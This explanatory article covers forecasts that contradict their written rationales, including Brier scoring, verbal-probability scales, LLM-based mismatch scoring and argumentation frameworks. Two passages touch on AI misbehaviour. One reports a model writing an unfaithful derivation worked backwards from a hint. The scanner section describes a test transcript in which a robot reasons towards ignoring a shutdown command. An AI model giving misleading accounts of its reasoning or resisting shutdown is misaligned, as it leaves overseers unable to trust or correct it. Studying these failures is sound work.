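# Forecasts that contradict their own written reasons

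## What it means for a forecast to contradict its reasons

People who forecast events, for a living or in competitions, give a probability and often write a few sentences to explain it. Language models that forecast do the same. Usually the explanation and the number point the same way. In this invented case they do not:

> Question: Will the city's bus drivers go on strike before 1 March?  
> Reasons: "Members voted 94% in favour, talks broke off on Tuesday, and the last three times the union got this far it walked out. A strike is more likely than not."  
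> Probability of a strike: 20%

Readers who rely on the written reasons will expect a bus strike, even though the forecast gives it only a 20% chance. They can't tell from the text alone why the two conflict. The forecaster may have entered the chance of no strike by accident, left out a good reason for 20%, or written the reasons with little thought for the number.

### Questions, forecasts and scores

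A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a set date. Its resolution criteria are the rules for what counts as "yes", and the question resolves when the organisers apply those rules and declare the outcome. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank the forecasters by accuracy.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, reproduce a question from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, a forecasting contest on world politics that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The question was "Will six-party talks with North Korea resume before 1 January 2014?" A "yes" required representatives of all six governments to meet at one event officially described as a resumption of the talks. On 20 December one forecaster gave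 a probability of 2%, which was consistent with the written reasons. Time was running out, the forecaster wrote, Washington still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and Kim had not signalled that he would accept that.

The forecast is the 2%, the final probability that the organisers score when the question resolves. For questions that ask for a name or another short answer, the forecast is the outcome picked. The rationale is the written reasons that go with the forecast. ACE encouraged rationales but did not require them, and the winning team's forecasters wrote 424,764. Many were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. A phrase like that gives no reasons, so it cannot contradict a forecast. Karvetski and colleagues kept only rationales of ten words or more, and only the first that each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, which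 left 55,463.

The usual measure of accuracy for such questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 20% strike forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the drivers walk out and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if they stay at work. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

When a forecaster's written reasons are sound, entering a probability that contradicts them worsens the expected Brier score. Suppose the reasons imply an 80% chance of a strike, and that is the true chance. A forecaster who enters 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who enters 20% can expect 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. The difference of 0.36 is the square of the gap between the two probabilities. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster enters q,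 the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². If the true chance is instead 20%, entering 20% adds no penalty, and the error is in the written reasons.

### Kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is a disagreement between a rationale and the forecast it accompanies. To find one, someone has to convert the rationale into a probability, or at least decide which outcome it favors. The implied forecast is the probability that a reader, model or formula derives from the rationale alone.

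In a direction mismatch the rationale presents one outcome as likeliest and the forecast favours another. The opening example is one. So is this:

> Rationale: "The council has already found the money for the pay rise, so a strike is unlikely."  
> Forecast: 70%

In a size mismatch both favour the same outcome, but the certainty in the words differs from the probability:

> Rationale: "A strike is now all but certain. The only doubt is which day it starts."  
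> Forecast: 60%

A transcription error is a slip in turning a conclusion into a number:

> Rationale: "Both sides signed a two-year contract this morning. I put the chance of a strike at one in twenty."  
> Forecast: 95%

A reader can see the direction and size of a contradiction, but has to infer that a transcription error caused it. In the last example the inference is easy, because the forecaster wrote 5% in the rationale and entered 95%, and the two add up to exactly 100%. If the forecaster had written only that a strike was "very unlikely", the 95% would still look like a slip, but they might instead have changed their mind and forgotten to change the text.

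Karvetski and colleagues classify these contradictions a little differently. They had a language model, GPT-4o, score every rationale for sixty patterns of reasoning, each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The pattern "Forecast and Rationale Align" requires that the outcome the rationale presents as most likely has the highest probability, and that the uncertainty in the words matches the size of the number. "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" applies when either condition fails, so it combines mismatches of direction and size. A separate pattern, "Forecaster Error", covers mistakes in turning a judgment into a number, such as describing a small chance and then entering a large one.

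Mismatches of direction and size need separate labels because a single label hides how much a mismatch can worsen the expected score. A size mismatch can be more serious than a direction mismatch. If a rationale supports 55% and the forecast is 45%, the direction is wrong, but by the formula above this adds at most 0.01 to the expected Brier score. A rationale that supports 95% beside a forecast of 55% is only a size mismatch, but it can add 0.16. On a yes-or-no question, the dividing line is 50%, and forecasts close to it can cross it for trivial reasons. With more than two possible answers, the favoured outcome is the one with the highest probability, even if that is only 40%.

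A forecast can also match its reasons when the reasoning is poor. If a weak argument leads to exactly the number given, the forecast is poor but doesn't contradict its reasons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how language models forecast, had a model grade forecasts on five qualities, including how well the reasoning draws its evidence together and how well the prediction follows from the reasoning. The forecasting models differed substantially on both.

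### Incoherence, unfaithfulness and fair counterarguments

A mismatch occurs within one answer to one question, but forecasters can also contradict themselves across questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a candidate who may win by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the probability of winning by at least 1% can't be lower. A forecaster who gives 40% to a win by at least 1% and 50% to a win by at least 5% breaks this rule, even if each number fits its own rationale. These forecasts lack cross-question coherence, which is agreement among one forecaster's probabilities on logically related questions.

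Incoherence can be detected from the probabilities alone, without a rationale. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured it in fifteen language models by treating the stated probabilities as betting prices and calculating the profit a bettor could lock in. In one case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return were 0.4000 and 0.3833, a total of 0.7833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each part and sells a third of a unit on the whole gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a coherent forecast can be inaccurate, since a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. Similarly, a forecast can match its rationale even when both are foolish.

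Rationales can still help repair incoherence. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile related forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the reasoning behind each forecast but by only 2.7% without it, so the reasoning evidently contained information that the numbers did not.

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. It is easy to confuse with agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The question of faithfulness comes up mostly for a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry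 problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal activity, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented arithmetic to fit. Because the derivation agreed with the answer, a check for mismatches between them would not have detected that the derivation was unfaithful.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) also holds, as a matter of definition, that a chain of reasoning consistent with its answer may be genuine step-by-step work or an explanation after the fact, and that the two cannot be told apart by observation alone. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential news articles from a forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this moved the forecast most, the written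 reasoning did not change to match. Karvetski and colleagues caution that human rationales, too, may leave out tacit reasoning or justify a number after the forecaster has settled on it.

A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer is some evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful, because a reader who followed the steps would not arrive at that answer. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without any mismatch, as in the trigonometry case. Barez and colleagues describe a geometry solution in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without comment. The 13 came from something outside the text. Since the answer was right even though the text was wrong, the example is a reason not to assume that a forecast's number is wrong when it contradicts the written reasoning.

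A third source of confusion is a rationale that gives the other side its due:

> Rationale: "The strike fund is nearly empty, a mediator arrives on Monday, and the drivers lost public sympathy last year. Even so, neither side has moved on pay since the autumn, so I expect a strike."  
> Forecast: 75%

Three considerations point to "no" and one to "yes", but the forecast does not contradict its rationale, because the forecaster gave the deadlock over pay more weight than the rest and said so in the conclusion. Anyone who only counted the considerations would wrongly report a direction mismatch. One of Karvetski and colleagues' sixty patterns is "Dialectical Reasoning", in which a forecaster acknowledges conflicting factors with words such as "however" or "on the other hand". They expected it to be associated with better accuracy. A check that penalised such rationales would push forecasters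 to leave out evidence against their forecasts. Rationales that list considerations but never state a conclusion are harder to judge, because the reader has to guess the weights, and the number may rest partly on an unstated base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened).

### Who relies on rationales

Decision-makers use written explanations, often without noticing, to choose which judgments to trust, but they do not always look for the right things in them. When Karvetski and colleagues compared human ratings of ACE rationales with the results, the ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length and at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. In a later study with other questions, forecasters rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. The correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.19, but length still strongly influenced the ratings. A long,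 factual rationale can therefore lead readers to trust a forecast that it does not support. Even without expertise in the subject, though, readers can check whether the rationale and the forecast agree.

Language models write more and more of these rationales, and they now forecast about as well as professionals, at least on the short-dated, clearly defined questions used in tournaments. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional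 records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The institute had last polled its superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the large margins by which Metaculus's professionals used to win, but those margins had almost vanished by spring 2026.

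Models now forecast roughly as well as professionals, so readers should interpret a mismatch between a model's forecast and its reasons differently. When models forecast badly, a reader who saw 20% beside an argument that a strike was likely could take the mismatch as another sign of a weak forecaster and ignore both. Now the 20% may be as good as a professional's estimate even though the argument is poor, or the argument may be sound but not reflected in the number.

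Anyone who has to act on the bus forecast therefore needs to work out whether the 20% really conflicts with the reasons, or whether they have misjudged how likely the reasons make a strike. If there is a conflict, it may be a fault, or the forecaster may have had good grounds for 20% that were left out of the text. The reader also has to decide whether to keep the 20%, replace it with the number the reasons imply, choose a number in between, or send the forecast back and ask about it.

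## Detecting a mismatch by reading the rationale

Suppose another forecaster answers the question about the bus drivers like this:

> Rationale: "The union's deadline passed without a walkout and both sides are talking again. There is still a small chance of a strike if the next pay offer disappoints the drivers."  
> Forecast: 70%

A reader can check this answer for a mismatch in four steps:

1. State the outcome that the text treats as likeliest. Here it is no strike before 1 March.
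2. State how certain the text sounds, as a range of probabilities. "A small chance" of a strike could mean anything from about 5% to 45%.
3. Compare both with the forecast. The 70% favours a strike and lies well outside the range.
4. Record the result as no mismatch, a direction mismatch, a size mismatch or "no conclusion stated". This is a direction mismatch. Note any sign of a transcription error separately. There is one here, because 70% is what the forecaster would have entered by giving a 30% chance of a strike the wrong way round.

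The reader needs to know the resolution criteria first, because they determine what the number refers to. In the question about six-party talks with North Korea, "yes" required all six governments to meet. If a forecaster predicted a meeting between only Washington and Pyongyang, the rationale would favour "no", even if it sounded hopeful. Dates matter too. A forecaster could write "The drivers will probably strike this spring" and give a 20% chance of a strike before 1 March without contradiction.

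Some rationales list considerations without stating a conclusion. The reader should record the conclusion as missing, because any probability would come from the reader's own weighing of the arguments. One way to make that weighing explicit is an argument graph, which gives each argument a numerical strength.

### Turning words into numbers

The range for "a small chance" is the weakest part of this check. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several psychology studies into a table of 115 phrases with an average probability for each. "Likely" averages 65.5%, "unlikely" 19.8% and "small chance" 29%. The average for "small chance" is less reliable because it is based on only 27 ratings, compared with 2,227 for "likely". Some forecasters may also use "unlikely" and "a small chance" interchangeably, even though their averages are nine percentage points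 apart.

An average is useless for words that people interpret too differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who largely agreed on the meaning of "likely", "probable" and phrases such as "slight chance", but not of "possible" or many verb forms. If the strongest statement in a rationale is that a strike is possible, the rationale does not state a conclusion.

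Some organisations fix the meanings by decree. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, is the directive on written analysis from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It gives analysts two sets of seven terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
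| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Small chance" is not on the list. The 5% to 45% range in the bus example covers the two nearest terms, "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and includes the 29% from Duan and colleagues' table.

ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Tournament forecasters have no such rule, so one might write, "I have high confidence that a strike is unlikely", and enter 25%. The probability word is "unlikely", and "high confidence" may only mean that the evidence is good. A scorer who read "high confidence" as part of the probability would expect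 a forecast close to zero and wrongly report a size mismatch.

An official scale applies only to writers who follow it. "Likely" means 55–80% under ICD 203, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 60–90% at NATO and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A forecast of 58% accompanied by the word "likely" would fit the ICD 203 range but fall below the other two.

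Ordinary readers don't share the ICD 203 meanings either. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability the writer might have meant. Without guidance, people's ranges overlapped the ICD 203 ranges by 32% on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets after the probability word raised the overlap to 66%, while a link to a table helped little.

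Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure gave lower scores to more precise readings of a term. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored 60%, although that whole range lies inside 55–80%. When they gave full marks in such cases, the averages rose to 51% without guidance and 82% with brackets. Agreement was lowest for "unlikely" on both measures. The average of 19.8% for that word in Duan and colleagues' table falls just below the ICD 203 range of 20–45%, so a forecaster who writes "unlikely" and enters 15% is using the word much as other people do, but a scorer using ICD 203 would still report a size mismatch.

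Readers also tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones when they interpret phrases such as "very unlikely", according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A forecaster may mean 3% by that phrase while the reader infers 12%. Readers are therefore most likely to report a size mismatch where none exists when the forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

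When a language model reads the rationale, the probabilities it assigns to the words also need checking. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked nineteen models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

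Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four smaller models had larger errors than if they had always answered 50. Asking for an explanation made most models steadier but confused a few. When explaining its answer for "almost certain", one model estimated how often that exact prompt would appear in ordinary text and answered 1%.

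A model may also use expressions of confidence differently from people, which makes its rationales harder to check. Duan and colleagues assigned each phrase a confidence value based on how often a model's quiz answers were right when it used the phrase. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" had a value of 35.5% and its "I think" 71%. These values are too unstable to serve as a conversion table. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's "not completely confident" had a value of 0.3% on medical questions and 76% on science questions. The values also measure accuracy on quiz questions, not the chances of future events. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a small gap between a model's words and its number as a contradiction.

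Direction mismatches, where the rationale and the forecast fall on opposite sides of 50%, are much safer to judge than size mismatches. "Unlikely" falls below 50% and "likely" above it on all of these official scales and in the averages for human readers, so changing the table used to convert words into probabilities rarely changes a direction mismatch, but it can easily create or remove a size mismatch. A scorer should therefore convert words into ranges, decide in advance how far outside the range a forecast must fall to count as a mismatch, and report how many size mismatches remain under a different table.

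### Scoring sixty patterns at once

Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each rationale on all sixty of their patterns in a single request. The prompt begins with the scoring instructions and a definition of each pattern, without worked examples, followed by the question, the answer options, the resolution criteria, the dated forecast and the rationale. Scores run from 0 to 2, with 1 for partial or mixed evidence. The model returns the sixty scores and a one-sentence summary of the forecaster's reasoning.

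Three of the patterns concern mismatches. The bus answer should score 0 for "Forecast and Rationale Align" because its forecast matches neither the outcome the text favours nor the certainty of the wording. It should score 2 for "Forecast and Rationale Misalign", which requires only one of those mismatches, and 2 for "Forecaster Error", because it describes a small chance but gives a large number.

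GPT-4o found some alignment in nearly all the tournament rationales. It found Forecaster Error in fewer than 1%, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped that pattern from their analysis of accuracy. Alignment was one of the most useful patterns in that analysis. A scorer can recognise a slip only when the text makes it obvious, so slips may be more common than GPT-4o's count.

Scoring every rationale with GPT-4o cost about $400, or roughly $0.007 each. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, would cost about $0.018 each.

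To check the reliability of the scoring, Karvetski and colleagues repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the two models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was .59 over all sixty patterns, which is usually considered moderate agreement. It was above .60 for Statistical Reasoning, for example, but below .20 for some other patterns. They plot every pattern but do not discuss the three alignment patterns separately, so the overall kappa is a poor guide to how often two models would agree that a particular forecast contradicts its rationale.

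Simple percent agreement would be a worse measure. If a pattern occurs in 1% of rationales, two scorers who never report it will agree every time and miss every case. Anyone relying on the alignment patterns should measure agreement on a sample that contains many mismatches.

How the model is asked also affects its scores. On a random sample of 500 rationales, shuffling the order of the patterns left 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged, and omitting the pattern names from the output left 82% unchanged. When Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score each pattern in a separate request, only 59.6% of the scores stayed the same, and 14% moved by the full two points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% stayed the same.

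The alignment patterns were among the worst affected. When GPT-4o scored each pattern alone, it gave "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" a 2 on 497 of the 500 rationales and "Forecaster Error" a 2 on 473. Someone who asked only about misalignment would have concluded that almost every forecaster contradicted themselves. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that seeing related definitions together helps the model distinguish the patterns. A shorter check should at least offer "align" and "misalign" as alternatives in the same request. It should also include some rationales already known to match or contradict their forecasts, to catch a scorer that gives everything the same label.

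### Reasoning Consistency Scanning

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) describes a scanner designed for transcripts of AI safety tests. In these tests, a model reasons about a dilemma or a question about itself and then gives an answer, usually a plan or a multiple-choice letter. The scanner uses a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the question, reasoning and answer and apply a series of checks in a fixed order. If there is no answer, it labels the transcript "not applicable". Otherwise it assigns the first of six subtypes that fits, or "consistent" if none does.

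Santano tested the scanner on sixty transcripts with known labels. Precision is the share of the scanner's labels that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that it found.

| Subtype, in the order checked | What counts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or gives a preamble without engaging with it | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible directions before the answer | 0 | 0 |
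| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and builds towards no conclusion | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning abandonment | The reasoning raises specific considerations that the answer ignores | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced so specific an answer | 0.83 | 0.83 |

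The fixed order is meant to keep the scanner from labeling every problem a reversal. The prompt also instructs it to distinguish the options a model explores from the conclusion it reaches, so a rationale that discusses the case for the other side should still be classified as consistent.

Overall precision was 0.96 and recall 0.71, so most of the scanner's reports were right, but it missed many cases. It caught none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning. The choice of model made a large difference. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a recall of only 0.39.

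These results probably overstate how well the scanner works. Santano chose Opus 4.6 because it performed well on the same sixty transcripts, and made the inconsistent ones by editing real transcripts from a single test. Some of the edits created contradictions more obvious than many that forecasters make. In one, a warehouse robot reasons at length that it should ignore a shutdown command, but in the altered answer it accepts the command.

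Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from three models, and it flagged between 0% and 26% of them as inconsistent, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about which stage of its development a piece of text came from. Most of those cases were flagged for perfunctory reasoning, but Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning, so the full version may have been more detailed. Many of the DeepSeek V4 Pro cases were flagged for absent reasoning, and one published example had no reasoning text. An empty or very thin rationale implies no forecast to contradict, so these cases aren't mismatches between a rationale and a forecast. The overall rates are therefore a poor measure of how often models contradict their stated conclusions.

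Reasoning reversal is the subtype closest to a direction mismatch. In one published case, Gemini had to decide where some computer build files came from. The summary of its reasoning first favoured pretraining and ended by favouring a test, but Gemini answered pretraining. The scanner reported a reversal with high confidence. That fits the summary, but the model could have switched back to pretraining in reasoning that the summary left out.

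Reasoning abandonment is harder to apply to forecasts than to written answers. One model, asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill living organisms, planned a brief refusal with some general guidance and then gave only the refusal. A reader can see that the guidance is missing. But if a rationale mentions that a mediator arrives on Monday and the forecast is 75%, a reader can't tell from the number whether the forecaster ignored the mediator or gave the visit little weight.

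The two schemes agree about the bus answer with its forecast of 70%. Under Santano's procedure, there is an answer, the reasoning engages with the question, and it is neither contradictory nor confused. The next check asks whether the conclusion and the answer point in different directions. They do, so the label is reasoning reversal and the procedure stops. Keeping the rationale and changing the number shows where the schemes part. These are the labels that the definitions call for:

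| Forecast of a strike | Four-step check | Karvetski and colleagues | Santano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No mismatch | Align 2, Misalign 0 | Consistent |
| 48% | Size mismatch | Align 0 or 1, Misalign 1 or 2 | Consistent |
| 70% | Direction mismatch | Align 0, Misalign 2 | Reasoning reversal |

At 48% the forecast still favours no strike, but only barely, and "a small chance" implies a lower probability than that. Santano's procedure has no label for this because it was designed mostly for answers that are not probabilities. Karvetski and colleagues' patterns detect the problem but score it much the same as a reversed forecast. To tell the two apart, a scorer has to record both the favoured outcome and the range, as in the four-step check.

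### Whether the scorer should see the forecast

Both schemes use informed scoring, in which the scorer sees the forecast while reading the rationale. In blind scoring, the scorer reads the question, the resolution criteria and the rationale, writes down the forecast the rationale implies, and only then sees the actual forecast.

Informed scoring needs one request per rationale, and seeing the forecast can help the scorer interpret vague wording. "A small chance" can mean 8% or 30%, and a scorer who knows that the forecaster entered 8% can accept it. But seeing the number can also hide real mismatches, because a scorer who sees 48% may read "a small chance" as a more serious possibility than the words suggest. The single-pattern results show that a scorer who sees the number can also make the opposite error and find mismatches everywhere. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of their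 prompt, but all of them included the forecast, so how much it influences scoring is unknown.

Blind scoring means estimating the forecast a rationale implies without seeing the actual forecast, so the actual forecast can't influence the estimate. Comparing the two then takes only subtraction, and others can repeat the comparison with a different threshold. Blind scoring takes a little more work and produces more false reports of size mismatch when the rationale is vague. Scoring the same rationale blind several times helps, because a wide spread in the estimates shows that the text doesn't imply a specific forecast.

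A model that reads a rationale with the forecast hidden can still see what the event is, and its own opinion of the event can affect how it reads the text. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using an uncertain phrase about a statement. Seven translated the phrases much as people do, but the models' answers depended far more than people's on whether the statement was actually true. Petridis and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that a model gives the same phrase a higher probability when it believes the statement.

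A scoring model could distort a study of past forecasts if its training data included the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster wrote that a strike was "unlikely" and entered 10%, and the drivers then walked out. A model trained on news of the strike might score "unlikely" as 35% and report a size mismatch. If there had been no strike, it might have scored the same word as 15% and reported no mismatch. Mismatches would then appear to go with wrong forecasts merely because the outcomes had influenced the scores. The tournament questions that Karvetski and colleagues used had all resolved years before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so their main data carry this risk. They also scored forecasts on questions that resolved in summer 2025, whose outcomes GPT-4o could not have memorised.

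One precaution is to show the scorer only the phrase, not the event. This keeps the scorer's own estimate of the event's probability out of the score, but it also removes context that people use to interpret the phrase. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe. Using questions that resolved after the scorer's training data ended keeps this context and prevents the scorer from recalling the outcome, though its own estimate may still affect the score.

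Blind scoring also fails if the rationale repeats the forecast. Many forecasters end with a line such as "so I'm going with 20%". The scorer should first read the text with that figure masked, to judge what the reasons imply, and then compare the figure with the forecast. A rationale that ends in "20%" beside an entry of 80% is one of the clearest signs of a transcription error.

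## Calculating the forecast that the arguments imply

When a rationale states no conclusion, a person or model can use a formal method instead of guessing the weights. They split the text into separate arguments, arrange these in an argument graph, give each one a strength, and use a formula to calculate which outcome the arguments favour. The formula doesn't use the forecast, but anyone who has seen the forecast can still be influenced by it when choosing the arguments and their strengths, and those choices often decide the result.

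### Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) describes a method for groups that debate a forecast over time. Forecasters enter arguments of fixed types and vote on them, and their votes replace a written rationale. A debate opens with a proposal, which is a new probability and usually some evidence for it. In one example, forecasters debate whether the organisers will cancel or postpone the Tokyo 2020 Olympics. Someone proposes 75%, citing a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public wanted the Games cancelled.

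Others can then add increase arguments, which are reasons to go above the proposed probability, and decrease arguments, which are reasons to go below it. "This poll comes from an unreliable source" is a decrease argument. A pro argument supports another argument of any type, and a con argument attacks one. One pro argument for the claim about the poll is that the pollster has often been wrong about Japanese domestic issues.

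Forecasters vote only on the pro and con arguments, from 0 to 1. From one forecaster's votes, the system calculates the strength of each increase and decrease argument. It then subtracts the average strength of the decrease arguments from that of the increase arguments. The result is the forecaster's confidence score, which runs from −1 to 1. The system flags three kinds of forecast as irrational:

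- **Irrational increase:** the score is negative, but the forecast is not below the proposal.
- **Irrational decrease:** the score is positive, but the forecast is not above the proposal.
- **Irrational scale:** the forecast differs from the proposal by a larger fraction of the proposal than the size of the score allows.

Suppose a forecaster's score on the 75% proposal is −0.5. Her forecast must be lower than 75%, but the reduction can be at most half of 75%, so she can forecast anything from 37.5% to just under 75%. A forecast of 80% would be an irrational increase, and 20% would break the scale rule. The system blocks a flagged forecast until she changes it, changes her votes or adds an argument.

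The first two rules resemble a test for direction mismatches, except that the dividing line is the proposal instead of 50%. The scale rule catches size mismatches only when the forecast moves too far. Irwin and colleagues allow small moves because a forecaster may accept the arguments and still think they matter little to the question.

The scale rule is also lopsided. Because the score can't exceed 1, no forecast can be more than double the proposal. Even overwhelming arguments can't raise a proposal of 5% above 10%, whereas a proposal of 75% can fall to zero.

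To test the method, Irwin and colleagues replayed four debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, where 242 users had posted 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments. Those users had never voted on arguments, so the researchers used topic-modelling software to infer about 4,700 votes from the comments. A vote was 1 for approval, 0 for disapproval and 0.5 if the user had not mentioned the argument. The most common value was 0.5. Each proposal was the average of the forecasts made in that part of the debate. When a forecast broke a rule, the simulation replaced it with the nearest allowed forecast.

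The rules flagged 82% of the forecasts, more than half of them for scale. Replacing the flagged forecasts lowered the overall Brier score from 0.217 to 0.204, or about 6%. The score improved in three debates and worsened in the fourth, from 0.174 to 0.216. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 33%, but its table of scores doesn't support that figure.

A user who had mentioned none of the arguments still got a vote of 0.5 on each, so their confidence score depended on what other people had posted. The 82% therefore does not mean that four in five forecasts contradicted the forecasters' own reasons. The improvement in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because every replacement moved a forecast towards the proposal, which was the group's average. Pulling scattered forecasts towards their average tends to improve their scores whatever the arguments are.

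In *Argumentative Forecasting*, Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022) also report a small live test. People using the system had a 21% lower Brier score than a group using a chatroom, but they also made 151% more contributions to the debate and 57% more forecasts, so the flags may not have caused the improvement.

### ArguCast and the two thresholds

*ArguCast* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2023) describes a forecasting website of the same name that has a simpler scheme. Arguments support or attack an outcome or one another, and forecasters vote to agree or disagree with them. For each forecaster, an argument starts with a score of 1 if they agree, 0 if they disagree and 0.5 if they haven't voted. The outcome starts at 0.5, and a formula adjusts that score based on the arguments. The forecaster's own forecast then has to fall on the same side of 50% as the result. Gorur and colleagues proposed removing forecasters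 who failed this test before combining the remaining forecasts, but had not yet built the filter into the site.

Counting missing votes as 0.5 was a problem because it could restrict the forecasts of people who had not voted on anything. If another user had posted a single argument against the outcome, such a forecaster would get a result of 0.25 and would have to forecast below 50%.

*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) corrected this by giving an argument a score of 0 when the forecaster is unsure or hasn't voted. An argument now gets 0.5 whether the forecaster agrees or disagrees with it, but one they disagree with switches sides, so rejecting a supporting argument counts against the outcome.

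The 2025 paper also replaced the fixed 50% line with two thresholds. The first applies to the strength that the formula calculates for the outcome, and the second to the forecast. A forecast is coherent if one of these holds:

- The strength is above the first threshold and the forecast is above the second.
- The strength is below the first threshold and the forecast is below the second.
- The strength equals the first threshold and the forecast is within a small margin of the second.

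The second threshold is the probability one would expect before looking at the arguments. Gorur and colleagues give the example of a tennis player, whose threshold might be 50% for winning the next match, 20% for winning a tournament and 80% for winning at least one set. In their own studies of visitors to a London festival and of language models, they always set the first threshold at 0.5.

### The DF-QuAD formula

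All these systems calculate strengths with a formula called DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. It takes a starting score for the outcome and a strength between 0 and 1 for each argument:

1. Combine the supporters. Subtract each one's strength from 1, multiply the results together, and subtract the product from 1. With no supporters, the total is 0.
2. Combine the attackers in the same way.
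3. Subtract the smaller total from the larger. If the supporters are ahead, move the starting score that fraction of the way up to 1. If the attackers are ahead, move it that fraction of the way down to 0. If they are level, leave it alone.

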